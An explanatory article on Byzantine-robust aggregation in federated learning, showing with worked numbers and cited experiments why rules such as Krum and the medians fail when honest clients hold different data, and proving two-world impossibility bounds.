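# Limits of Byzantine robustness when honest clients hold different data

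## What does a Byzantine-robust server do, and what does it assume about clients' data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. The raw data never leave the client, which helps protect privacy but leaves the server with no direct way to check what a client sends. A client may malfunction, or someone may take control of it to damage the model.

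Researchers in distributed computing call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to protect federated training against Byzantine clients by changing how the server combines updates. Most of their rules limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest. An honest client with unusual data also sends such updates, so the server may treat it as an attacker.

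### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server chooses the clients for the round, often at random, and sends them the current model. The model is a long list of numbers, the parameter vector θ.
2. Each client measures the model's error, or loss, on its own data and computes the gradient, which is the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest. To save time it usually does this on a small random batch of its data.
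3. Each client sends its gradient to the server as its update.
4. The server combines the n updates into a single vector R and moves the model a small step against it: the new θ equals the old θ minus γR, where γ is the learning rate.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of this loop in which clients use all their data at every step. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses a version closer to practice, in which each client saves communication by taking several gradient steps on its own before sending back the resulting parameters. A server can apply the same combining rules to parameters as to gradients, although most of the theory concerns gradients.

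An ordinary server takes R to be the plain average of the updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can make that average equal any vector it likes. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients. Four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose average is 3. The fifth wants the server to compute −10, so it sends −62:

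(1 + 2 + 3 + 6 − 62) / 5 = −10

The model now moves in the wrong direction, by more than three times the correct distance. To make the average any other value U, the fifth client sends 5U − 12. Giving each client a fixed weight does not prevent this, because the attacker can rescale its message to match its weight. An attacker that cannot see the other updates cannot set the average precisely, but it can still ruin the average by sending a large enough number.

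### Who counts as honest

A Byzantine client may send anything. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) assumes that Byzantine clients can also collude and may know the state of every other client. Blanchard and colleagues also allow them to know the server's combining rule. This is deliberately a worst case, so a guarantee that holds against such clients also holds against a phone with a faulty memory chip.

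An honest client follows the training procedure, however unusual its data. The field did not draw this line so clearly at the start. In the published version of their work, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list "biases in local datasets" among the causes of Byzantine failure, next to software bugs and attackers. On that reading, a hospital with an uncommon mix of patients is a fault for the server to suppress. Later theory mostly goes by conduct instead, and the choice shows in the quantity that robust training tries to minimise. Allouah and colleagues write it as

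L_H(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ L_i(θ), summed over the honest clients i,

where n is the number of clients, f the number of Byzantine ones and L_i the loss of client i on its own data. This is the honest average loss. Every honest client has the same weight in it, the unusual ones included. Byzantine clients drop out, because nobody can say what their data are or whether they have any. The server cannot evaluate L_H directly, since it does not know which clients belong in the sum.

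Byzantine robustness requires fewer than half of the clients to be Byzantine (f < n/2). Suppose two of four clients send 0 and the other two send 10. The right answer is 0 if the first pair is honest and 10 if the second pair is. The server can't tell from the messages which pair is honest, so any number it picks is off by at least 5 in one of the two cases, and this error can be made arbitrarily large by widening the gap between the pairs. With an honest majority, the server knows that more than half of the updates are genuine, and every rule below relies on that.

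### Five substitutes for the average

Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average in step 4. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two cooperating Byzantine clients can defeat a simple rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose the honest clients again send 1, 2, 3 and 6, while one attacker sends 88 and the other sends 20. The 88 pulls the average of all six numbers up to exactly 20. Because the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, the server picks the second attacker's update.

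**Krum**, their own proposal, fixes this by ignoring distant updates when it scores a candidate. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. In the first example, with n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The update 2 has neighbours 1 and 3, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. The updates 1 and 3 each score 5, the update 6 scores 25, and −62 scores 8,065, so Krum returns 2. The proof of its guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which is slightly stricter than requiring an honest majority.

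Two other rules, both analysed by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, work on one parameter at a time. The **coordinate-wise median** sorts the clients' values for each parameter and keeps the middle one. For −62, 1, 2, 3 and 6 the middle value is 2, and it would still be 2 if the attacker had sent minus a million. The **trimmed mean** discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end of the example leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose average is also 2. Unlike Krum, which always returns a vector that some client sent, the coordinate-wise median can return one that nobody sent, because it may take its first entry from one client and its second from another.

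The **geometric median** treats each update as a single point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. Because the distances are not squared, a point's pull on the result does not grow as it moves further away. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 2. It withstands arbitrary corruption as long as the corrupted points carry less than half of the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues approximate it with a short series of weighted averages, which takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. A server can run their procedure under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums to the server, never individual updates. This requires all clients to follow the protocol faithfully, so the guarantee covers corrupted updates but not Byzantine clients in the full sense.

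**Centred clipping**, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, discards nobody. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and shortens any update that lies further than a radius τ from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is the update of client i and ‖·‖ denotes length. In the example, let v = 1 and τ = 5. The honest updates are 0, 1, 2 and 5 above v and keep their full effect. The attacker's update is 63 below v, and the rule cuts that distance to 5. The new v is 1 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 − 5)/5 = 1.6, and a second pass gives 1.72. No single client can shift the result by more than τ/n, which is 1 here.

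All five rules limit the effect of the −62, but they also fall short of 3, the true honest average, because they either discount the honest 6 along with the attack or let the attack offset it. The shortfall looks harmless with numbers this small, but it can become severe when honest clients hold very unequal data.

### Attacks that stay close

A value of −62 is a crude attack, and experimenters now test defences against subtler ones. Four recur throughout the literature.

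- In **sign flipping**, a Byzantine client computes its gradient honestly and sends the negative of it, which pushes the model uphill.
- In **label flipping**, it trains as instructed but on data with wrong labels. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, distinguish flips to any wrong class at random from flips to one similar class.
- In **inner-product manipulation**, also called Fall of Empires, the attackers choose their vectors so that the server's aggregate points against the true gradient, typically by sending a negative multiple of it.
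- In **"A Little Is Enough" (ALIE)**, they shift each parameter by a small amount that stays within the honest clients' own spread.

The inner-product manipulation attack in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) exploits a gap in earlier guarantees. These bounded the distance between the server's aggregate and the true gradient, but training also needs the aggregate to point in the right direction to make progress. In the paper's smallest example, three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with average 0.1, and two Byzantine ones are −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which is close to the honest average but has the wrong sign. The attack becomes easier as training goes on because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near an optimum, while the random variation between clients does not.

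The ALIE attack, from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), depends on the same variation. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, which it may be able to do using only the data of the clients it controls. It then finds how far it can move from the mean while a few honest clients still lie further out. With 24 corrupted clients among 50, the attacker's value becomes the median if two honest clients lie beyond it. If the values follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.75 standard deviations meets this condition with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard image classification dataset, corrupting 20% of the clients reduced the model's accuracy by 50%.

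An attacker of this kind relies on the differences among honest clients' updates to avoid detection. The damage it can do therefore depends on how large those differences are and what causes them.

### Two reasons why honest clients disagree

Honest clients' gradients differ partly because of random sampling. A client that computes its gradient on a small batch gets a slightly different result for each batch. The usual assumption is that these results equal the client's full gradient on average and that their variance around it is at most σ². The clients also hold different data, so their full gradients differ even without sampling.

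Averaging over more batches reduces the sampling noise in each client's gradient but not the difference between clients. Suppose one honest client has a full gradient of 1, another has a full gradient of 5, and σ² is 4 for both. From a single batch each, the server sees values that scatter by about 2 around 1 and around 5, and it can easily confuse the two clients. If each client averages 100 independent batches at the same model, the variance falls to 0.04 and the scatter to 0.2. The full gradients are still 4 apart, so if anything the second client stands out more clearly. Karimireddy and colleagues note in their bucketing paper that larger batches do not make the gradients any more alike when each client holds different classes of images. Real training only approximates this averaging, because the model changes between rounds, but it still reduces the noise more than the difference between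 clients.

To do mathematics with the second kind of disagreement, one has to put a limit on it. Allouah and colleagues use the following condition, which they took over from work on federated learning without attackers. For every θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

The sum again runs over the honest clients, and ∇ denotes a gradient. The left side is the variance of the honest clients' full gradients around their average. On the right, G² is a constant, and B² sets how fast the variance may grow as the average gradient grows in norm. At an optimum of the honest average loss, the average gradient is zero, so the B² term vanishes and the variance is at most G².

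Two small examples show what each constant measures. In the first, two honest clients have the losses (θ − a)²/2 and (θ + a)²/2, which are smallest at θ = a and θ = −a. Their gradients are θ − a and θ + a, the average is θ, and the variance is a² everywhere, so G² = a² and B² = 0 satisfy the condition. In the second, which Allouah and colleagues construct from least-squares regression, one client has the loss θ²/2 and the other has a loss that does not depend on θ. The gradients are θ and 0, their average is θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows. No constant G² can bound it alone, but with B² = 1 the condition holds even for G² = 0. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, likewise describe G as reflecting how far apart the clients' preferred models lie, and B as reflecting how much their gradients differ in scale.

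Many earlier papers allow only a constant bound, which amounts to setting B² = 0. That excludes problems as ordinary as the second case.

### Measuring a rule

Robustness alone is not a sensible goal. As Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack and learns nothing. A useful measure has to compare the server's output with the average it would have computed had it known who was honest. The robustness coefficient κ does this. A rule has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors x_1, …, x_n and any subset S of n − f of them, its output x̂ satisfies

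‖x̂ − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S,

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. A smaller κ is better.

In the running example, the median is 2 and the honest average is 3, so the squared error is 1. The variance of the honest updates 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3.5, which gives a ratio of about 0.29. But the inequality must hold for every subset of four, since the server does not know which four clients are honest. If the honest updates were instead −62, 1, 2 and 3, and the attack were 6, the honest average would be −14. The median would be off by 16 and the variance would be 768.5, giving a ratio of 256/768.5, or about 0.333. A rule's κ must be at least as large as the worst such ratio over all possible inputs. Ruan and colleagues cite the general limit that no rule has a κ below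 f/(n − 2f), so κ cannot be zero when there are Byzantine clients. For five clients and one attacker, the limit is one third. How close particular rules come to this limit depends partly on whether the server mixes the updates first.

If honest clients send full gradients, the server's squared error in a round is at most κ times the variance of those gradients, which is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖²). Batch noise adds an error term that grows with σ². Choosing a different aggregation rule can change κ but not G² or B², which are determined by the clients' data.

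### The assumption of identical data

The first guarantees did not contain G² or B² because they rested on the assumption that clients' data did not differ. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the honest gradients in each round were independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient. They noted that drawing every training example uniformly and independently achieves this. Their theorem for Krum also required the noise to be small compared with the length of the gradient, a condition that larger batches help to meet.

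Yin and colleagues likewise assumed that all training examples come from a single distribution and that each client holds an equal number N of them. For strongly convex losses, which have the shape of a bowl with one lowest point, they showed that no method can push the error below the order of

(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

up to logarithmic factors, and that gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this order. Both terms shrink to nothing as N grows. Give every client enough data, and even a large Byzantine minority does almost no harm. The reason is that honest clients who sample from the same source come to agree ever more closely, which leaves the attacker less and less room. Pillutla and colleagues proved the convergence of their geometric-median method under the same assumption.

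Assuming that data are identically distributed across machines was reasonable for a company training a model on its own machines, since it can shuffle the data before distributing them. Baruch and colleagues, writing about that setting, described the assumption as central to distributed learning and to the defences built on it. In federated learning, each client keeps the data it collected, without shuffling, and Ruan and colleagues observe that identical distributions are rare.

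If clients hold identical data, the random variation from an honest client's choice of batches averages out over many rounds, so a client whose updates stay far from the others is almost certainly faulty or hostile. The server can't rely on this inference when clients hold different data, because an honest client's updates can then stay far from the others for as long as training lasts.

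## Why do robust rules fail when honest clients differ?

Robust rules can ignore almost half of the clients even when all of them are honest. If six clients each send +1 and five each send −1, the average is 1/11, or about 0.09, but the median, Krum and the geometric median all return +1. The median is the sixth of the eleven values in order, which is +1. If the server allows for two attackers, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours and returns the update with the lowest score. A +1 has five identical neighbours and two opposite ones, each at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 8. A −1 has four identical neighbours and three opposite ones, so it scores 12. The geometric median minimises the total distance to the updates, which for a point v between −1 and +1 is 6(1 − v) + 5(1 + v) = 11 − v, and this is smallest at v = 1.

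This error persists during training. Suppose each client's number a is its preferred model, with loss (θ − a)²/2. Gradient descent with any of the three rules moves θ to 1, where the honest clients' average loss is about 0.91, compared with about 0.50 at the true optimum, θ = 1/11. The outcome is also sensitive to a single client's value. If one client switches from +1 to −1, the average falls by 0.18 but the median falls by 2.

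Recruiting more clients does not help either. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing paper gives the general form of this example, in which any odd number of clients is split as evenly as possible between +1 and −1. As the number of clients grows, the average approaches zero, but the three rules still return +1 or −1.

The median, Krum and the geometric median all estimate a typical update. This is sensible when honest updates cluster around their average, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that Krum's guarantees depend on a tight cluster. Here the updates form two clusters and no client is near 0.09, so no single client can represent the rest. With many parameters, the geometric median may fall between clusters and match no client's direction of descent. Rules that use updates from both clusters do better in this example. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives 0.11, and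 centred clipping that starts from 0 with a radius of at least 1 returns the exact average.

### Losing accuracy without an attacker

In a 2022 ICLR paper, Karimireddy and colleagues tested robust rules on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They removed images until the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and divided them in equal blocks among 20 clients (an appendix lists 24), none of them Byzantine. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. On identically distributed data, those three rules came within about a percentage point of plain averaging. Centred clipping matched averaging in both settings.

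These accuracies overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers thinned out the test images in the same way. Each digit is about half as common as the one before it, so the three most common digits make up about 87% of the test images. A model can therefore score 87% without recognising any of the other seven. The researchers interpret results below 90% as a sign that the model learned only the two or three most common digits. The way they divided the data helps to explain this, because about half of the clients hold only the most common digit, and their similar updates form the largest cluster.

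Sampling noise can cause a similar failure when clients hold identical data and use very small batches, and larger batches fix it. In the eleven-client example, however, larger batches make the median's average error worse. Suppose each client's number carries bell-shaped noise with a variance of 4. The two groups then overlap so much that the median, averaged over many rounds, is about 0.1, close to the true average. If each client averages 100 batches, the noise shrinks, the groups separate, and the median's average rises to about 0.75, compared with 1 when there is no noise.

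### Copying an honest client

An attacker can create an imbalance when the honest clients are evenly split. Suppose five honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so their average is 0. A Byzantine client also sends +1. The server receives the same messages as before, six +1s and five −1s, and the three rules again return +1.

In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, all the Byzantine clients copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much weight and everyone else's too little. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to the honest update. It could discard exact duplicates, but the attackers could evade that check by adding a little random noise. To choose a target, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which those updates vary most. They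 then copy the client whose updates lie furthest out in that direction.

The researchers tested the attack on MNIST with all classes equally common and 5 of 25 clients Byzantine. The table shows the test accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | Clients hold identically distributed data | Clients hold different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
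| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The undefended average does best on heterogeneous data because copying an honest client is a weak attack on it. With one fifth of the clients Byzantine, the average moves only one fifth of the way towards the copied client. A defence is still needed, because a single attacker could ruin the average by sending a huge vector. The mimic attack may not account for all of the loss in the right-hand column, since Krum and the medians can lose accuracy on heterogeneous data without any attacker. Bucketing recovers part of the loss, but the attack also suggests a more fundamental problem, that any server may be unable to tell some honest clients from hostile ones.

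### More room for small shifts

Attacks such as ALIE, which do not copy any client, also benefit from heterogeneity. The ALIE shift is a fixed multiple of the honest values' standard deviation (about 0.25 for 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine), so it grows in proportion to the honest spread.

Suppose sampling noise gives one parameter's gradient a standard deviation of 0.2 across clients. If clients hold identical data, the attacker can shift the parameter by 0.05. If the clients' full gradients also differ, with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation is √(0.2² + 2²), or about 2.01. The attacker can then shift the parameter by about 0.5, which is ten times as far and just as hard to detect. Batches a hundred times larger would cut the shift to 0.005 for clients with identical data, but it would stay at about 0.5 when their full gradients differ.

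The server cannot simply tighten its filter. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 80% of them lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation from their mean, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attacker would remove most honest clients too.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of which ran the ALIE attack. They used Dirichlet splits, which draw each client's mix of classes at random; a smaller parameter α makes the clients more uneven. When α fell from 0.7 to 0.3, accuracy with the coordinate-wise median dropped from 34.0% to 25.6%. Accuracy with Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of adopting one, dropped from 31.0% to 12.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The geometric median reached only 18.1% at α = 0.7 and 20.1% at α =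 0.3. Each figure is the highest accuracy the run reached at any point in training, so these results are generous.

### Letting attackers in, or keeping honest clients out

Liu and colleagues tracked which updates entered the aggregate, because a low score under attack does not show whether the attackers' updates were included. With 10 of 50 clients again running ALIE on CIFAR-10, they compared identically distributed data with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5 and found two separate failures.

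Multi-Krum, the geometric median and DnC, which searches for outliers within a random sample of the parameters, are designed to use at least n − f updates, where n − f is the number of honest clients. On uneven data, these rules let in significantly more Byzantine updates, which pulled the aggregate away from the honest average. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the large number of parameters. A distance combines the differences in all the parameters, about 2.5 million in their network, into one number. If honest values vary independently and equally in each parameter, an honest update typically lies √2,500,000, or about 1,600, standard deviations from the mean. An attacker could therefore move a single parameter by 1,600 standard deviations, match the mean in all the others, and be no farther from the mean than a typical honest client.

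Other rules use fewer than n − f updates for safety. They include the coordinate-wise median, a variant of the trimmed mean called RBTM, and Bulyan, which selects updates much as Krum does and then trims the extremes. These rules kept the Byzantine updates out in both settings but still lost accuracy on uneven data, because they also left out some honest updates. The remaining updates still give a good estimate of the honest average if honest updates are nearly alike, but the estimate can be far off if honest updates differ, as it is when the median drops the five −1s.

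A rule that accepts more updates keeps more unusual honest clients but makes it easier for attackers to get malicious updates accepted, while a rule that accepts fewer does the reverse.

Liu and colleagues tested their diagnosis by building a defence that treats the two problems separately. The server splits every gradient into random groups of parameters and applies an existing robust rule to each group. It then scores each client by its distance from the rule's output, summed over all groups, and averages the gradients of the n − f clients with the lowest scores. The small groups make it harder to hide a shift, and the final average keeps as many updates as there are honest clients. Under ALIE at α = 0.5, this raised Multi-Krum from 37.0% to 55.7%, the median from 28.8% to 46.6% and the geometric median from 15.4% to 52.7%.

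The diagnosis does not predict every result. DnC accepts many updates, but it reached 61.1% in the same test without any splitting. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters where each client is one writer, it fell to 8.3% under the Min-Max attack, which pushes malicious updates as far out as the distances between honest ones allow. A rule's success against one attack on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against other attacks or on other datasets.

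### Later experiments

Recent experiments show the same pattern. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet split at α = 0.3. Under an ALIE-style attack, plain averaging reached 68.1% accuracy, the geometric median 60.9%, the trimmed mean 59.0%, the coordinate-wise median 49.2% and Multi-Krum 38.7%. This version of the attack is milder than the full one because the attackers did not coordinate or observe other clients' updates. When they sent large random noise instead, averaging fell to 9.4%, while Multi-Krum reached 72.6% and the coordinate-wise median 71.3%. Neither averaging nor Multi-Krum is therefore a safe choice when the type of attack is unknown. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that, with three malicious clients out of ten and uneven CIFAR-10 data, existing robust rules were often no better than guessing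 under the attack that hurt them most.

The mimic attack also remains a problem. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran it with 50 honest and 5 Byzantine clients per round, and mixed each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum or the trimmed mean. A single shared model reached only 46% to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each client held two classes, and 70% to 71% on FEMNIST. Training one model for such different clients is hard even without an attack, so the attack may not explain all of the shortfall. On FEMNIST, however, the researchers compared the result with attack-free training, and the shared model did substantially worse under attack.

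Milder heterogeneity does much less harm. Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, compared rules without attackers on Dirichlet splits at α = 0.5. With ten clients on MNIST, the coordinate-wise median reached 93.0% accuracy, against 95.2% for averaging. With 20 clients and twice as many rounds, the median led by 94.8% to 93.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the median was the most accurate of the seven methods tested. The large losses without an attacker in the earlier MNIST experiment came from a far more extreme split, in which most clients held a single digit and some digits were very rare. Real data can also be difficult. On skin images from several hospitals, with no attacker, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 18.2% for Krum at the worst-served centre.

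The effect of model size is less clear, because most of this evidence comes from small image-recognition networks. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on a 12-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Under ALIE, Multi-Krum reached 45.4% and the coordinate-wise median 46.7%. When the server split the gradients, they reached 57.2% and 60.7%. The weakness was still present in ResNet-18, but that network is small by current standards, so the result gives little basis for estimating the losses in a large language model.

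## Can any server tell an unusual honest client from an attacker?

No server can always tell an unusual honest client from an attacker. An attacker can invent a dataset, follow the training procedure on it, and send exactly the updates that an honest client with such data would send. Karimireddy and colleagues used this to prove that no training algorithm can guarantee finding the best model when honest clients hold different data. Their proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages but the best model is different.

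### Two worlds with the same messages

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, θ, and at most two of them are Byzantine. Clients 1 and 2 send gradients of the loss (θ − 4)²/2, which is smallest at θ = 4. Clients 3 to 10 send gradients of θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The server is told that at least eight clients are honest, but not which ones.

In World 1, clients 1 to 8 are honest. Two have unusual data and six have ordinary data, so the honest clients' average loss is smallest at (2 · 4 + 6 · 0)/8 = 1. Clients 9 and 10 are Byzantine but behave like ordinary clients.

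In World 2, clients 3 to 10 are honest, and their average loss is smallest at θ = 0. Clients 1 and 2 are Byzantine and train on invented data that favour θ = 4.

Each client returns the same gradient in both worlds for any model the server sends, so the server's algorithm ends at the same θ in both. Its excess loss, which is the honest clients' average loss at θ minus the minimum of that average loss, is (θ − 1)²/2 in World 1 and θ²/2 in World 2.

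| Final model | How a server could arrive at it | Excess loss in World 1 | Excess loss in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median, Krum, geometric median or trimmed mean | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Splitting the difference | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | Plain average of all ten clients | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Trusting clients 1 and 2 fully | 0 | 0.5 |

Moving θ away from 0.5 in either direction raises the excess loss in one of the worlds, so every algorithm has an excess loss of at least 0.125 in World 1 or World 2. Choosing θ at random does not help. A server that picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss has an expected excess loss of 0.25 in both worlds, which is worse than always choosing 0.5.

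The size of this error depends on how much honest clients may differ. In World 1, two honest gradients are θ − 4 and six are θ, so their average is θ − 1 and their variance is (2 · 3² + 6 · 1²)/8 = 3. The heterogeneity condition therefore holds with G² = 3 and B² = 0. It also holds in World 2 because the honest gradients there are identical.

If clients 1 and 2 favoured θ = 5 instead, the variance in World 1 would be about 4.7. A server that knew the limit of 3 could conclude that at least one of the two was Byzantine. A larger G² allows honest clients to be more unusual, but it also allows attackers to deviate just as far without being detected.

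### From the example to a general bound

The calculation works for any numbers. Let f clients favour θ = z and the other n − f favour 0, and let every loss have curvature μ, so that a client favouring a has the loss μ(θ − a)²/2. If the f unusual clients are honest, the best model is fz/(n − f); if they are Byzantine, it is 0. Halfway between the two, the excess loss is (μ/8) · (fz/(n − f))² in both worlds. The variance of the honest gradients in World 1 is

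G² = μ²z² · f(n − 2f)/(n − f)²

Substituting for z gives

excess loss ≥ G² · f / (8μ(n − 2f))

With n = 10, f = 2, μ = 1 and G² = 3, the right side is 6/48 = 0.125, as before.

The curvature appears in the denominator because, when losses are flatter, the optima must be further apart to produce the same differences in gradients. With μ = 0.1 and G² still 3, clients 1 and 2 would favour 40 instead of 4. The best models in the two worlds would be 10 and 0, and the unavoidable excess loss would rise to 1.25.

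In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved this formula as a limit on every algorithm when B² = 0; a positive B² makes the limit worse. Their theorem covers honest average losses that are strongly convex with constant μ, which means that they curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. The earlier theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues gives the same dependence without the exact constant. For any algorithm, there are clients on which the excess loss is at least of the order

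(f/n) · G²/μ

and the squared norm of the honest average gradient is at least of the order (f/n) · G². The limit on the gradient matters for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. There, researchers usually aim only for a point where the gradient is zero, and the theorem rules out a guarantee of reaching one. In the ten-client example, the squared gradient at θ = 0.5 is 0.25 in both worlds.

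Karimireddy and colleagues used a slightly different pair of worlds, in which World 1 has no attackers at all. If all ten clients in the example are honest, the best model is 0.8. The server must now compromise between 0.8 and 0, and its excess loss is at least 0.08 in one of the two cases. A server that protects itself against two attackers may therefore lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. (Their proof gives the constant in the excess loss as 1/4, where the calculation yields 1/8, but this does not affect the order.)

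Longer training does not lower the bound, because the argument would still hold if every client sent the server its entire loss function. More computing power does not help either, because the messages contain no further information to extract. Recruiting more clients leaves the bound unchanged if the Byzantine share stays the same. With 1,000 clients, 200 of them Byzantine, and G² = 3, it is again 0.125. Larger batches remove sampling noise, but the example contains none. More data per client helps only if it makes the clients more alike and so reduces G². This happens when all clients sample from one source, as Yin and colleagues assumed, but not when they serve different populations.

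The bound describes the worst case. For every algorithm, some set of clients forces an error of this size, but a particular federation may do better. If the honest clients' losses share an optimum, for instance, the bound can be zero. Nobody can prove a worst-case limit of a higher order, because Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that their algorithm reduces the squared gradient norm to the order of (f/n) · G².

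### Earlier forms of the argument

The idea predates research on heterogeneous federated learning. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) considered a dataset in which only a fraction α of the points is genuine and the rest may be anything. If α is one half, the fake points can be distributed exactly like the genuine ones except for a large shift. No method can then tell which half is genuine, and the error grows with the shift.

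Their solution was list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers instead of one and guarantees that at least one is accurate. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of genuine points whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. Given enough points, a list of about 1/α candidates contains one within a distance of order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. Once α reaches 0.51, one candidate is enough.

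These results also apply to clients because the main theorems concern convex loss functions, with data points as a special case. The genuine functions need not come from a common distribution, as long as the spread of their gradients is bounded. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) cites Charikar and colleagues among those who showed that heterogeneity prevents an arbitrarily accurate model.

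The older work measures spread by the largest variance in any single direction, whereas G² adds up the variance over all directions. The two are equal in the ten-client example, which has only one direction. If honest clients differ slightly in each of many directions, the largest variance can be far smaller than G², and the error limit of Charikar and colleagues shrinks with it. The (f/n) · G² bound is therefore most accurate when a few clients all differ from the rest in the same way.

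The closest precursor is *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020). They proved that training together without a trusted server is exactly as hard as agreeing on a vector close to the average of the honest participants' vectors. One half of the proof gives each participant a loss equal to the squared distance from its own vector, so finding the best model means finding the average. Simple quadratic examples like the one above therefore reveal limits on learning in general.

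Their impossibility proofs rely on a property they call quasi-unanimity. If n − f of the n vectors received are identical, the algorithm must return that vector, because those n − f vectors may come from all the honest participants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues allow an error only in proportion to K, the largest difference between honest vectors, so they allow no error when the honest vectors are identical. In the ten-client example, eight clients favour 0, so the algorithm must return 0. In World 1, this is 1 away from the honest average, while K is 4. The ratio of error to K is 1/4, which equals f/(n − f), the best that any algorithm can achieve in their setting if all messages arrive on time.

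Requiring a finite robustness coefficient κ has the same consequence. A rule's squared error can be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, which is zero in World 2, so the rule must ignore clients 1 and 2. In World 1, its squared error is then 1 and the variance is 3, so κ must be at least 1/3, which matches the general lower bound f/(n − 2f). The rule's excess loss in World 1 is 0.5, four times what a server could achieve by choosing the midpoint between the two worlds' honest averages. The usual definition of robustness therefore commits the server, before it sees any data, to ignoring the unusual clients in this ambiguous case.

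Late messages can double the server's error. Suppose four honest clients favour 0, four favour 4, and both attackers pretend to favour 0. The honest average is 2. If the server waits for only eight of the ten replies, and two of the honest clients favouring 4 are slow, it receives six replies of 0 and two of 4. The six could be from all the honest clients among those eight, so the server must answer 0, and its error is 2 instead of 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this doubling, from f/(n − f) to 2f/(n − f), is unavoidable when attackers can delay honest messages and the algorithm waits for n − f replies. Their lower bounds also apply to systems with a trusted server.

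### What the argument assumes

The two-world argument depends on four premises, each supporting a different part of its conclusion: the server must return one model for everyone, it has no information about the clients beyond their messages, attackers may behave in any way, and the goal is to minimise the honest clients' average loss.

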